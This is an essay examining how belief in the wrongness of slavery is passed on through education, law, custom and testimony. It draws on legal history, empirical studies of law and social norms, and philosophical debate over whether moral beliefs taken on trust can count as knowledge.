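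Both sides in these disputes accept that slavery was wrong, but they disagree about how much of the history the public should see. Supporters of the orders are right that pupils get a distorted picture if they hear about slavery but not about the people who fought it. That would justify adding panels in Philadelphia about abolitionists, but not removing the ones about the people Washington enslaved, because nobody can judge a country's moral progress without knowing where it started.

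### Moral education and indoctrination

Each side also accuses the other of indoctrination. In *A Theory of Moral Education* (2018), the philosopher Michael Hand defines indoctrination as giving people beliefs that they hold for reasons other than evidence and argument. He therefore argues that teachers may teach a moral standard as correct if it is soundly justified and they help pupils understand why. Where reasonable people disagree about whether a standard is justified, teachers should present the arguments and leave the question open.

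Hand distinguishes this from training children's habits and feelings. A parent can't wait until a two-year-old understands why he shouldn't bite before teaching him not to. Hand thinks such training is legitimate when the standards are justified, and that it isn't indoctrination because it doesn't give the child a belief about their justification.

By this test, a school may teach that slavery was wrong, provided it also teaches the reasons. The January order includes "celebration of America's greatness" in patriotic education, but reasonable people differ on whether such celebration is proper, so teachers should leave that question open. They should do the same with the claim that the United States is fundamentally racist. A school that teaches only the conclusion about slavery, and relies on pupils never hearing it questioned, comes closer to indoctrination than most people would expect,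 even though the conclusion is true. Much depends on whether it is rational to believe something on a teacher's word, which is a question about moral testimony.

Hand's own justification for basic moral standards has difficulty explaining why slavery is wrong. He argues that because people are roughly equal in power, have limited sympathy for one another and compete for scarce goods, cooperation would break down without shared rules against killing, stealing and lying. But slaveholders kept a profitable system going for centuries by denying equal power to the people they enslaved. Hand can reply that this system was never secure, as the slave revolt in Saint-Domingue showed. Teachers could also use other arguments against slavery, since the test does not depend on his argument.

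It is harder to say who should apply the test. A teacher in Virginia in 1850 might have concluded in good faith that the biblical defence of slavery was sound, and taught it as correct. Hand's standard requires a justification that really is sound, so the teacher would have been wrong, but he could not have known this from his own point of view. If he had also taught his pupils to examine the arguments, as Hand requires, some of them might have found the mistake.

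## What do law and custom preserve that belief alone would not?

Children learn moral conclusions from other people, but they also grow up under laws and customs that keep working whether or not anyone explains them. If every parent and teacher in Ohio stopped mentioning slavery today, nobody there could buy a person tomorrow, because no court would enforce the sale and the police would arrest the seller.

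A law preserves a moral conclusion in four ways. It puts the conclusion in words, so later generations receive the same text. It leaves persuasion to those who want a change. It binds people who disagree, and it lets people infer what those around them accept. Laws preserve bad rules in the same ways as good ones, and a single sentence of American slavery law contains both a good rule and a bad one.

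### A sentence from 1787

The Thirteenth Amendment to the United States Constitution abolished slavery and involuntary servitude in 1865 "except as a punishment for crime". Congress had used nearly the same words in the Northwest Ordinance of 1787, which kept slavery out of the territory north of the Ohio River. When the Senate debated the amendment in 1864, Charles Sumner of Massachusetts warned that the phrase seemed to permit enslavement as a punishment, and he proposed a declaration that all people are equal before the law. Jacob Howard of Michigan preferred the "good old Anglo-Saxon language" of the Ordinance, and the Senate kept it. Oregon had also copied the formula into its constitution, which banned slavery "otherwise than as a punishment for crime" (OPB, 2022).

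A written text preserves its mistakes too. Herman (2026), in *The 160-Year Fight to Actually Eliminate Forced Labor in America*, describes how Southern states used the Thirteenth Amendment's exception for criminal punishment to push thousands of freed people back into conditions close to slavery. Mississippi's code of 1865 required Black people to show written proof of a home or a job every January. The authorities could arrest those without it as vagrants, fine them, and hire them out to whoever paid the fine. States also leased convicts to mines, railways and plantations, and Alabama did not stop until 1928. In 1871 Virginia's highest court described a convict as "the slave of the State".

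### Who has to win the argument

Restoring slavery in the United States would require a constitutional amendment, which normally needs a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and ratification by three-quarters of the states, now 38 of 50. Thirteen states could block it by taking no action, so opponents would not need to have their arguments ready. When John Woolman urged his fellow Quakers to give up slavery in the eighteenth century, the law was on the slaveholders' side, and a Quaker who wanted to go on owning slaves could do so by ignoring him.

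State constitutions are easier to amend, and recent votes on the exception for convicts show that the burden there falls on those seeking change, because confusion helps the existing rule. In 2016 Colorado asked its voters about the "removal of the exception to the prohibition of slavery". The proposal lost by almost 18,000 votes, and the radio station HPPR (2016) reported that critics thought the clunky wording had confused people. Colorado removed the exception two years later, after a plainer question. Gamble and Ellis report in *Why Louisiana Voted Not To Abolish Slavery* that a similar measure failed in Louisiana in 2022 after voters heard that its language was too ambiguous to support.

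Between 2018 and 2024, voters in eight states removed slavery language from their constitutions. Oregon was one of them, but Wilson (2022) reports in *Oregonians remove slavery language from state constitution, though by 'shockingly close' margin* that more than 686,000 people voted to keep it, even though nobody had run a formal campaign against the change.

On the same day in November 2024, Nevada and California voted on whether to ban involuntary servitude as a punishment. 2 News' *Nevada Question #4* records that 60.6 per cent of Nevada voters agreed to remove language authorising "slavery and involuntary servitude" as a punishment. California's constitution already banned slavery outright but allowed involuntary servitude as a punishment, so the word "slavery" was missing from the official summary of Proposition 6. The California Secretary of State's *Prop 6* lists no argument submitted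 against the measure, but voters rejected it. ABC News' *California voters reject measure that would have banned forced prison labor* reports that prisons there can still make people work, often for less than a dollar an hour.

The contrast suggests that the background conclusion is attached to the word "slavery". Hardly any voter in either state would defend slavery, but many do not count a prisoner's compulsory work as slavery, and the amendment's drafters arguably made that view easy to hold. However, two states are weak evidence, and California's voters were in a punitive mood, as they also approved longer sentences for some theft and drug crimes that day.

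### People who never agreed

Kentucky's legislature rejected the Thirteenth Amendment in February 1865 and did not ratify it until 1976. Mississippi's rejected it that December and ratified it in 1995. Neither rejection kept slavery legal, because enough other states had ratified the amendment by December 1865 to make it binding everywhere. Until then, tens of thousands of people in Kentucky were still legally enslaved, because the state had stayed in the Union and Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation had not applied to it.

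Persuading Kentucky's slaveholders one at a time might have taken generations. The law abolishing slavery required only that they obey, and their children grew up in a state without slave markets, whatever their parents told them. Much of what law adds to belief is this ability to establish a practice before people accept the reasons for it. The practice lasts even if the next generation never hears those reasons.

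### Abolished, but not a crime

A government can end slavery in law by no longer recognising ownership of people, so that no court will return a runaway or enforce a bill of sale. It can also make it a crime to treat someone as property, but many governments took only the first step.

*Antislavery in Domestic Legislation* (Allain and Schwarz, 2021) presents the results of a project that began in 2016. The project's *Antislavery In Domestic Legislation data set* covers the constitutions, criminal codes and labour laws of all 193 United Nations member states, with more than 4,000 provisions from over 700 statutes. Monash University's *Major new database reveals slavery is still not illegal* reports that, at the launch in 2020, the researchers had found no criminal law against slavery in 94 states (49 per cent), no criminal penalty for forced labour in 112, and no law making servitude a crime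 in 179.

Schwarz called the belief that slavery is illegal everywhere a "popular myth", and the World Economic Forum (2020) reported that prosecutors in 94 countries could not charge a person with enslaving another. This is true of that specific charge, but nearly all countries now have laws against human trafficking, and prosecutors can often use those, or laws against kidnapping and assault, to convict someone who holds slaves.

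Without a specific offence of slavery, other criminal laws can fail to protect victims, as they did in France. Siwa-Akofa Siliadin arrived in Paris from Togo in 1994, aged fifteen. For several years she worked about fifteen hours a day for a couple, without pay, and slept on a mattress on the floor of the children's room. France had abolished slavery in its colonies in 1848, but its criminal code had no offence of slavery or servitude, and an appeal court acquitted the couple of the charges prosecutors brought. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that French law had failed to protect her.

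The Court decided, however, that Siliadin had been held in servitude and not in slavery, because the couple had not exercised a genuine right of legal ownership over her. It applied the 1926 Slavery Convention, which defines slavery by the exercise of powers of ownership over a person. On that reading, no one could count as a slave in a country that had abolished slavery.

Australia's High Court read the 1926 definition of slavery differently in 2008. Wei Tang ran a brothel in Melbourne, where five Thai women each had to work off a debt of more than 40,000 dollars. Nobody in Australia could legally own another person, but the judges held by six to one that exercising the powers of an owner was enough. The definition thus helped the court recognise slavery without legal ownership, though the outcome also depended on the judges reading it well. Britain created a specific offence of holding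 someone in slavery or servitude only in 2009, 176 years after Parliament voted to free the slaves in its colonies.

### What people infer from a law

Laws may also affect what people believe, and same-sex marriage has given researchers an unusually good case to study. In *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Paluck (2017) distinguished people's own opinions from their impressions of what others think, two things pollsters often conflate.

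The Association for Psychological Science's *Supreme Court Ruling on Gay Marriage Changed Perception of Norms* describes research that began with an experiment before the Court's ruling of June 2015. Some participants read an invented expert opinion that a ruling in favour of same-sex marriage was very likely, and others read that it was very unlikely. Those who expected a favourable ruling were more supportive of same-sex marriage and thought that others were too.

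Tankard and Paluck then surveyed the same 1,063 people five times between March and late July, before and after the real ruling. This time people's opinions did not move, but their estimates of other people's support rose sharply. Behavioral Scientist's *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans' Views Toward Abortion Change?*, by Paluck's research group, describes the rise as twice as large as the growth in personal support over the previous fifteen years. The comparison is presumably not in percentage points, since personal support had grown by twenty or more. The survey ended four weeks after the ruling, so it could not detect later changes in opinion.

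The group later found a case in which people's sense of public opinion moved in the opposite direction from the Court. In May 2022 someone leaked a draft of the decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion. The researchers had been following about 3,000 people, and again their own opinions did not change. But their estimates of how many Americans supported legal abortion rose, a change half the size of the one in 2015. Protests had filled the news, and the researchers suspect that people learn more about social norms from the public reaction to a ruling than from the ruling itself.

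People may learn little about social norms from an old and uncontested law against slavery, because nobody celebrates it or marches against it. Law matters more when a case is unclear. *Normative Ambiguity, Social Norms, and the Expressive Power of Law* (2025) reports a survey experiment with 2,913 people, in which a legal rule changed their impression of social norms most when a situation was ambiguous, and less when they had other information. *Law and Norms* (Lane and Nosenzo, 2019) had found in a similar experiment with about 800 people in Britain and China that laws often, but not always, influence perceived norms. Most people need no statute to judge an auction of human beings, but they might need one to judge an employer who keeps his maid's passport and says it is for her own good.

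Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral*, describes four experiments with 1,053 participants recruited in Canada. Each read about ten acts in fictitious countries, such as burning a flag or abandoning a shopping trolley. People rated the same act as more wrong when they learned that it was illegal, even if the offender had broken the law unintentionally. The effect also held when the law came from a totalitarian government that gave its citizens no say, but it was no longer significant when local people's opinion of the act conflicted with the law. Using invented countries keeps existing loyalties from affecting the ratings, but it also gives participants little besides the law to base their judgements on, which probably makes the law seem more influential than it is in their own country.

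### Whether opinions follow

Over a longer period, some people's attitudes do seem to change with the law. Eugene Ofosu and colleagues used tests of anti-gay bias that roughly a million Americans took on a website over twelve years. States legalised same-sex marriage at different times, so the researchers could compare the trend in each state before and after. Bias was already falling, and after legalisation it fell about twice as fast. But McGill Reporter's *Same-sex marriage legalization associated with reduced anti-gay bias in U.S* notes that the decline was sharper where states had acted locally, and that in the 15 states that had not, bias rose once the Supreme Court imposed the change. Eric Hehman, the senior researcher, told McGill University (2019) that changing attitudes may also produce the laws. The people who took the tests were volunteers, who may differ from other Americans.

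Aksoy, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Do Laws Shape Attitudes?*, tried to separate the effect of laws on attitudes from the effect of attitudes on laws. They applied a method called difference-in-differences to surveys of more than 325,000 people in 32 European countries between 2002 and 2016. Suppose the share of people who accept gay relationships rises from 60 to 70 per cent in one country after a new law, and from 60 to 66 per cent in a similar country without the law. The second country's rise is an estimate of how much acceptance would have grown in the first country anyway, so the law's estimated effect is the remaining four points.

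By this method, laws recognising same-sex couples raised the share of people who thought gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish by 3.5 percentage points, about a third of the ten-point increase over the whole period. Views on immigrants and other social issues did not change systematically with the laws, which suggests that the result does not just reflect a general liberal drift. Aksoy and colleagues also made a cruder comparison between countries with and without such laws, and found differences three to ten times larger. Most of the gap between those countries therefore comes from tolerant countries being more likely to pass such laws.

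Badgett, Carpenter and colleagues conclude in *A review of the effects of legal access to same-sex marriage* that attitudes have mostly improved with legalisation, with some evidence of backlash. They warn that most of the studies predate advances in the difference-in-differences method. Economists have shown that when places adopt a law at different times, the older calculations sometimes use early adopters as the comparison group for late ones, even though the law may still be changing attitudes in the early group. This error can reverse the sign of an estimate. The few newer studies that correct for it mostly agree with the old ones.

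These findings can be reconciled. Tankard and Paluck followed the same adults for five months, and most adults keep their views. The other studies compared whole populations over years, during which old people died and young people grew up with the law in place. A law could therefore do little to change a fifty-year-old man's views and still have a considerable effect on his grandchildren's, though none of these studies followed families long enough to show this.

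Laws can also change what people think without changing what they do. In *Shaping societal norms*, Chen and Fillin-Yeh (2025) paid data-entry workers to transcribe news reports of American court rulings on obscenity, randomly assigning them progressive or conservative rulings. Progressive rulings made workers' attitudes more liberal and shifted what they thought others accepted, but did not change the behaviour they reported.

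### A law that hastened weddings

Amirapu, Asadullah and Wahhaj (2025), in *Can the law affect attitudes and behavior*, found in a study of real behaviour that a law can make a custom worse. Bangladesh had banned marriage for girls under 18, but 59 per cent of women in their early twenties had married before that age. In 2017 parliament raised the maximum prison term for adults who take part from one month to two years, and let courts approve an early marriage if it was in the child's best interests.

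The researchers showed short films to 971 women in 80 clusters of villages and to some of their relatives. The films told nearly the same story, about the proposed marriage of a fifteen-year-old girl. One version mentioned only the old law, another the harsher penalties, and the last both the penalties and the new clause. Ten months later the researchers asked by telephone which of the women's adolescent daughters had married.

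Daughters in families that had heard only about the harsher penalties were 7 percentage points more likely to have married than daughters in families that had heard about the old law. The increase appeared only where the girl's father or a family elder had also seen the film. When asked at what age a girl should marry, men who had learned about the new law gave an age eight to ten months lower on average. Amirapu and colleagues think that some parents hurried weddings through before courts began applying the new law, and that elders, who are responsible for upholding the custom, resisted a law so far from it. Telling families about the exception as well made the increase smaller and statistically insignificant, but did not delay marriages.

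The result about marriages comes from a small sample. By the last call, the researchers had information on 305 daughters and had lost touch with about a fifth of the mothers. But a similar rush to marry happened in British India, which first set a minimum age of marriage in 1929. Child marriages rose sharply in the six months before that law took effect.

### Custom without conviction

The Bangladeshi elders were enforcing a custom of the kind that the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri analyses in *Norms in the Wild* (2017). She defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow on condition that they believe most people in their reference network (the people whose behaviour and opinions matter to them) follow it, and also believe that most of them think it ought to be followed. She calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation.

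Suppose a father would like to keep his daughter at school until she is nineteen. His neighbours' daughters marry at sixteen, and he expects gossip if his does not, so he finds her a husband. A neighbour who privately feels the same sees the wedding and concludes that people expect girls to marry at sixteen. A village could keep the custom for decades with hardly anyone in favour of it.

In Saudi Arabia, a custom limiting women's work persisted partly because men misjudged one another's views. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, surveyed young married men in Riyadh. Most thought women should be free to work outside the home but underestimated how many others agreed. When the researchers told a random half of them the true figure, 32 per cent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of the rest.

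Bicchieri distinguishes social norms from moral rules, which people follow whatever others do. Someone for whom the wrongness of slavery is a moral rule would refuse to own a person even in a town full of slaveholders. A person in Leeds today cannot find out whether she would refuse, because everyone she knows would be appalled by slavery and she has never been offered a slave. If Sauer is right about his time traveller, many people would not refuse. But custom can still restrain them. A society in which half the people firmly believed slavery was wrong and the other half only feared disapproval would look the same from outside as one in which everyone firmly believed it.

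Custom also governs conduct that law does not. No statute stops a man from telling a dinner party that his ancestors were right to keep slaves, but his hosts will probably not invite him again. Custom has no written text to check, however, and people can be wrong about what it requires, as the men in Riyadh were.

When law and custom conflict, custom can persist for a long time. French colonial rulers ended the legal recognition of slavery in Mauritania in 1905, and the independent government abolished it again in 1981 and made it a crime in 2007. Some families there still treat others as slaves, a status that passes from mother to child, even though these people have for generations had the legal right to leave. Many of them depend on their masters for land and food, and some have been taught that obedience is a religious duty.

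### Hatred that outlasted its targets

In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth traced the custom of attacking Jews in German towns over nearly six centuries. When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, many people accused Jews of poisoning the wells, and they attacked Jews in about seven in ten of the roughly 320 towns with a Jewish community. Voigtländer and Voth asked whether these were the same towns in which people attacked Jews in the 1920s.

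Hatred of Jews often persisted in the same German towns from the Middle Ages to the twentieth century. Violence against Jews broke out in the 1920s in about 8 per cent of the towns that had had a medieval pogrom, and in about 1 per cent of those that had not. Only about twenty towns had violence in the 1920s, and only one of them had not had a medieval pogrom. But the medieval pogroms also predicted votes for the Nazi Party, attacks on synagogues, deportations and the number of letters that townspeople wrote to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*. Most German towns had expelled their Jews by the sixteenth century, and few Jews returned before the nineteenth, so people must have passed on the hatred without having Jewish neighbours. The link was weaker in towns with a lot of trade or immigration, which may mean that outsiders made the hatred less likely to be passed on, or that merchants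 had a reason to get along with outsiders.

*The Political Legacy of American Slavery* (2016), by the political scientists Avidit Acharya, Matthew Blackwell and Maya Sen, reports a similar trace of slavery. It combines the 1860 census with surveys of about 40,000 white Southerners from around 2010. Those living in counties where slaves had been a larger share of the population were less likely to be Democrats or to support affirmative action, and they expressed more resentment of Black people. The differences are modest. In counties where the enslaved share of the population had been 20 percentage points higher, the share of white residents who identify as Democrats today is about two points lower.

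Acharya and colleagues argue that emancipation itself strengthened these attitudes. White landowners in the cotton counties still wanted cheap labour after losing their slaves, and Black voters threatened their control, so they had more reason than people elsewhere to enforce racial hierarchy through violence and segregation. Parents then taught their children to accept it. Slavery's effect on attitudes is weaker in counties where tractors reduced the need for farm workers earlier. Voting Republican is not a moral failing, and political scientists disagree about whether the usual survey questions on racial resentment measure prejudice or a general dislike of government help. The finding about colder feelings towards Black people is harder to dismiss.

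### How much of this is noise?

Economists have published many persistence studies, which link present attitudes to events in the distant past, and some of the results look too strong. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly points out that neighbouring places resemble one another in soil, religion, wealth and much else. Standard calculations may therefore treat a hundred towns along one river as a hundred separate pieces of evidence when they are not. Two maps on which values change gradually from place to place are quite likely to match by accident, and these calculations will make the match appear highly significant.

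Kelly tested 27 persistence studies from leading journals by replacing the historical cause with random numbers that varied smoothly across the map. In many cases the random numbers accounted for the modern outcome better than the history did. A similar problem may affect a 2020 study by Jonathan Homola, Miguel Pereira and Margit Tavits, which reported that Germans who live closer to former Nazi concentration camps are less tolerant of outsiders. Thomas Pepinsky, Sara Wallace Goodman and Conrad Ziller replied that the pattern disappears when one compares people within the same state, so it may reflect regional differences with some other origin.

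Voigtländer and Voth compared towns with others nearby, and their result held up, which makes it more credible than results from comparisons of distant regions. Acharya and colleagues compared counties within the same states. Neither comparison rules out some older local difference that caused both the pogrom in 1349 and the violence in the 1920s. A study that links two dates shows that something lasted, but it does not show that parents were teaching it to their children in 1600. A journal is also more likely to publish a paper about a hatred that survived for six centuries than one about a hatred that died out in two, so the published cases probably exaggerate how long attitudes usually last.

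That uncertainty is about how often, and how, custom preserves a bad norm over centuries. Shorter and better-documented cases, such as the marriage of girls in Bangladesh and slavery in Mauritania, show that custom and law can preserve bad norms. The effect of the Thirteenth Amendment is also clear without statistics, since thirty-eight states would have to agree before anyone could restore chattel slavery in the United States or remove the amendment's exception for convicts.

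## Can a moral belief taken on trust be knowledge?

A pupil who learns at school that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen has probably never split water herself. She relies on a teacher, who relies on chemists, and nobody doubts that she knows it. A pupil who learned from her parents, teachers and the law that slavery is wrong seems to be in the same position. But many philosophers think morality is different, and find it odd for an adult to accept a moral conclusion on someone else's word.

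The philosopher Alison Hills supplied the standard example. Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but has recently realised that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them further, she asks a friend she knows to be trustworthy, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes her. Most people feel that she should have made up her own mind, although accepting her friend's answer would have seemed sensible if she had asked whether fish feel pain.

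Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, calls a moral verdict given without reasons "pure" moral testimony. She finds the unease about it puzzling, because Eleanor could apparently gain knowledge by trusting her friend, and objecting to gaining knowledge is strange.

### The case against taking someone's word

The simplest solution would be to say that there is no moral knowledge, so the friend has none to pass on. Hills rejects this because anyone who believed it should stop making moral judgements, whereas people who are uneasy about Eleanor want her to make a judgement of her own. Hills also rejects the idea that moral knowledge exists but cannot be passed on. Some of it is a skill, such as knowing how to be kind without being patronising, and people rarely learn a skill from a description. But the claim that one ought to be kind is an ordinary statement, which a person can learn from someone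 else. Robert Hopkins took a similar view in 2007. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, he thinks testimony can supply moral knowledge, and that the trouble with relying on it comes from a further requirement that people grasp the reasons for their moral beliefs themselves.

Hills thinks Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which is a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation and give one in her own words. She can work out the verdict from the reasons and the reasons from the verdict, and do both in similar new cases. This last ability matters most for inherited conclusions. A pupil who knows that slavery is wrong, but not why, may fail to recognise it in a new form, much as the British navy failed to see that limes were a poor substitute for lemons.

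Understanding also affects how much credit a person deserves. Kant described a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because honesty is good for business. Hills imagines another who does so only because someone told him it was right. She thinks he does the right thing, perhaps from decent motives, but is not responding to what makes it right, which is that the money belongs to the customer.

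Hills allows exceptions for children, and for adults with good reason to think that their judgement is biased or poor. She borrows an example from the philosopher Karen Jones, in which Peter sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at noticing it, so he ought to believe the women he knows when they tell him that a man is sexist. So she concludes that an adult who relies on pure moral testimony usually falls short of an ideal, but does not always do something wrong.

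### Advice about weddings and rude emails

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) argues that taking moral beliefs on trust raises no special problem. People often take moral advice. An engaged couple might ask a friend whether it would be fair to expect the richer set of parents to pay more for the wedding, and a woman who can't tell when her emails are rude might ask someone who is a better judge of tone. Sliwa compares this to a junior doctor asking a senior one about an X-ray, since doctors learn to read X-rays by seeing many of them. Another reason for the couple to ask is that they have a financial interest in one answer, and thinking harder might only help them find excuses for it.

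Sliwa then explains why some cases still seem wrong. In one, Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his expensive suit to save her. It is disturbing that Sam doesn't know the answer, but since he doesn't, asking is the best thing he can do. In another, a woman asks her mother for advice so that she can blame her mother later, which is bad for reasons unrelated to testimony.

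Eleanor's case goes wrong because thoughtful people disagree about eating meat. She happened to ask a friend who opposes it, and an equally sensible friend might have told her the opposite. Sliwa points out that the same problem arises outside morality. If experts disagreed about whether a painting was a Monet, its owner couldn't settle the matter by believing whichever expert he met first.

Sarah McGrath is cautious for a different reason: reliable moral advisers are hard to identify. Anyone can compare a weather forecaster's record with the weather, but a person can check a moral adviser's record only by using her own moral judgement. Sliwa replies that people have no independent check on their own moral judgement either, so this gives them no reason to prefer it to an adviser's. Arithmetic also lacks an independent check, yet people still trust one another about it. McGrath nevertheless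 argues in *Moral Knowledge* (2019) that people can get moral knowledge in all the ways they get ordinary knowledge, including from other people.

Elizabeth Harman's *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far* (2019) gives a case in which it is hard to deny that someone learns a moral fact on trust. Kevin is wondering whether to fail a student who missed a major paper because of trouble at home. He asks a more experienced colleague, who is in a hurry and says only that failing the student would be wrong. Harman thinks Kevin now knows this, though he would be better placed if he also knew why.

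David Enoch goes further in *Moral Deference*, arguing that trusting someone else can be a duty because people ought to reduce their risk of acting wrongly. Suppose that Kevin judges such cases correctly six times in ten and his colleague nine times in ten. If Kevin insists on deciding for himself, the students bear the extra risk so that he can have the satisfaction of working it out. Enoch still finds relying on others "fishy", and he traces this to the emotions. Moral feelings are usually responses to the particular thing that is good or bad. Someone who feels guilty because he hurt his sister is responding to her pain, but if he feels guilty only because he was told he did wrong, he is responding to that verdict and not to her pain.

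These positions are closer than they look. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a post on a philosophy blog, accepts that testimony gives at most knowledge, not understanding, but points out that a belief can be less than ideal without being bad. If that is right, the pupil who has only heard that slavery is wrong has something left to learn, but she may still know that it is wrong.

### One friend's opinion and everybody's

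Unlike Eleanor, who relied on one person's word about a disputed question, the pupil relies on nearly everyone's word about a question that hardly anyone disputes. Most of the objections to Eleanor therefore don't apply to the pupil. She doesn't have to pick the right friend or identify a moral expert, because almost any adult would tell her the same thing.

*Moral Deference* (2018), a philosophy teacher's blog post, suggests that the pupil is typical. When the teacher asked an ethics class why slavery was wrong, the students' main reason was that everybody thought so, and they found philosophers' arguments complicated and rather silly. The teacher sees nothing wrong in this as such, and argues that the word of Frederick Douglass, who escaped from slavery and became one of the most famous abolitionists, is probably a better reason to think slavery wrong than any argument a student could make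 up. That seems right, because a student's own argument can fail for reasons unconnected with slavery. But the students cited general agreement rather than Douglass, and agreement is a much weaker reason unless it has a good basis.

Sliwa's point about controversy implies that an abolitionist's daughter in Boston in 1850 could not have come to know that slavery was wrong just by trusting her father, because intelligent people disagreed about it. Her great-granddaughter could have learned it that way, since by then people agreed. On this view, uptake (the spread of a moral idea into common belief) lets a child know by hearing it what her ancestors could know only by examining the case for it. However, hardly any white adult in Jamaica disputed slavery in 1750, so a planter's son who accepted slavery because he trusted the adults around him would have met Sliwa's condition too. Agreement therefore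 can't be enough, and defenders of testimony have to explain what else testimony needs to give knowledge.

### Testimony all the way down

*Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?* (Jones 2025) questions most philosophers' assumption that someone must work out a moral conclusion in another way before testimony can justify believing it. Erich Jones examines a view he calls testimonial foundationalism, which makes two claims. The first is that when someone says an act is wrong, the hearer has some justification for believing it, which contrary evidence can defeat. The second is that nothing else provides basic justification for moral beliefs. On this view, people may still reason from moral beliefs they have received, but reasoning alone would never give them a first one. Jones does not say that the view is true, only that philosophers have dismissed it too quickly.

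A small child whose teacher says that Jupiter is the largest planet seems justified in believing it, though she knows nothing about the teacher's reliability. Jones sees no reason why moral statements should be different. Testimony is also less mysterious than other proposed sources of moral knowledge. Some philosophers doubt that moral intuition exists, and others doubt that people can perceive wrongness as they perceive colour, but nobody doubts that people tell one another things.

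His most original argument is based on the absence of moral prodigies. Some children do mathematics at an adult level, as Srinivasa Ramanujan and Terence Tao did when young. If moral knowledge came from intuition, as many philosophers think mathematical knowledge does, some children should discover moral truths on their own. But no child has written a great work of ethics, and adults don't go to children for moral advice. This is what we would expect if moral justification comes only from other people.

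The argument is weaker than it looks, because there are no child prodigies in history, law or psychiatry either. Those subjects, like Aristotle's practical wisdom, presumably take long experience of people. Jones considers this reply and objects that intuitionism treats ethics like mathematics, where experience matters little. That is a problem for some intuitionists, but others could hold that an intuition is only as good as a person's grasp of the situation. Jones's own view may also predict prodigies. If moral justification came only from what other people say, a ten-year-old with an excellent memory who had read thousands of moral books should be well on her way to wisdom.

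The view does fit moral education well. Parents tell toddlers not to hurt the cat, and proverbs and children's stories pass on moral lessons in forms that are easy to remember. It also explains how someone with no training in philosophy can be justified in believing, on his mother's word, that it is wrong to kick dogs for fun.

### Who told the first person?

The main difficulty is what Jones calls the obvious objection. He imagines a cave dweller, Ugg, who tells Grugg that harming other cave dwellers is wrong, which nobody has ever said before. If all moral justification comes from testimony, Ugg has none, because nobody has told him this. It is then hard to see how he could pass any on to Grugg.

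Jones replies that a speaker can give a hearer knowledge that the speaker lacks. He uses two examples from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey. In one, a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds still teaches it well from the best evidence, and her pupils come to know that it is true. In the other, a hospital wrongly tells Hans that surgery will make him hallucinate trees. He then sees a real tree and mentions it to Bruno, who doesn't know about the surgery. Hans has reason to distrust his eyes, but Bruno seems to know that there is a tree. Jones concludes that the speaker's reliability is what matters, and every theory of moral knowledge has to explain why anyone's moral beliefs are reliable.

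In both examples, unlike in Ugg's case, something other than testimony connects the speaker's words to the facts. The teacher is reliable because biologists examined fossils and living species, and Hans is reliable because his eyes work. If Ugg is reliable because he notices that injured people suffer, then noticing their suffering seems to be a source of moral justification too, so testimony is not the only one. If he isn't responding to anything, he is guessing, and Grugg is lucky if the guess is right.

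Jones says that his view can use whatever explanation of reliability its rivals use, such as Enoch's idea of a pre-established harmony. Roughly, the idea is that evolution inclined people to value survival, survival really is good, and so moral beliefs tend to match moral facts without being caused by them. This would help explain how Ugg's moral beliefs could be reliable, because a rule against injuring one another helps a group to survive. It is much less helpful for explaining reliable beliefs about slavery, because slaveholding often made the owners' families richer and safer, so valuing survival would not obviously lead people to condemn it.

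The view also has an awkward consequence for enslaved people. A girl born into slavery might be told all her life by her owners and minister that her condition is just. On Jones's view, she could be justified in thinking otherwise only by reasoning from some other moral statement she had heard, such as the Golden Rule. Even if every slave society contained such a statement, it seems wrong that her justification for resenting the sale of her sister should depend on having heard it.

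### The planter's child

Jones admits that his view allows what he calls justification laundering, in which a man says something without justification, it spreads, and he becomes justified in believing it when someone repeats it to him. Jones replies that rival theories have similar troubles. On some of them, a person with inconsistent beliefs could drop one at random to make the rest consistent, and would then be justified in holding the rest. That may be a fair defence of the theory, but the history of slavery contains something close to a real case. A planter in 1830 told his neighbours that slavery was good for the slaves, heard the same from them and from the minister, and taught it to his children with growing confidence.

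The parity problem is that a planter's child who was taught that slavery was right and a pupil today who is taught that it is wrong get their beliefs in the same way, from people they have every reason to trust, and each feels certain. The child's belief was false, so it was not knowledge. The pupil's belief is true, but she may simply have been lucky in when and where she was born. The philosopher Catherine Wilson, in *Was it Always True that Slavery was Wrong?*, raises a similar question about the ancients, many of whom were reflective people with the same basic emotions as people now. She writes that they had one set of justifications and "we have a different set".

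Nicholas Smyth's *Moral Knowledge and the Genealogy of Error* makes the demand more exact. Suppose Suzy sees a stick in an aquarium, thinks it is bent, and finds that a thousand people agree with her and one doesn't. She can explain her belief by saying that human eyesight is generally good. But if ten thousand people with equally good eyesight think the stick is straight, her explanation fails because it applies equally to them. Smyth concludes that anyone who claims moral knowledge must also explain why so many others went wrong, and that explanation must not apply equally to the person making the claim.

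He thinks the usual explanations fail. Earlier generations had false beliefs, for instance about the intelligence of women or Africans, but these may have been excuses for their moral attitudes instead of causes, as when someone disgusted by cockroaches says that they spread disease. Self-interest and religion did distort moral beliefs in the past, but the modern belief in equality also grew partly out of the religious idea that all souls are equal before God, and it served the interests of the lower and middle classes. People in the past were not obviously less consistent either, since someone can consistently think that strangers matter less.

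Smyth shows that no single explanation covers every moral error in history, but the pupil doesn't need one that does. She needs a relevant difference between how she came to her belief about slavery and how the planter's child came to theirs. An example from chemistry shows where to look for one. In 1770 a student might have learned from an excellent teacher that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. A pupil today learns about oxygen in the same way, and nobody denies that she knows about it. Both students trusted their teachers, but in the years between them chemists had weighed what was left after burning. The pupil's knowledge depends on that work, even if she has never heard of it.

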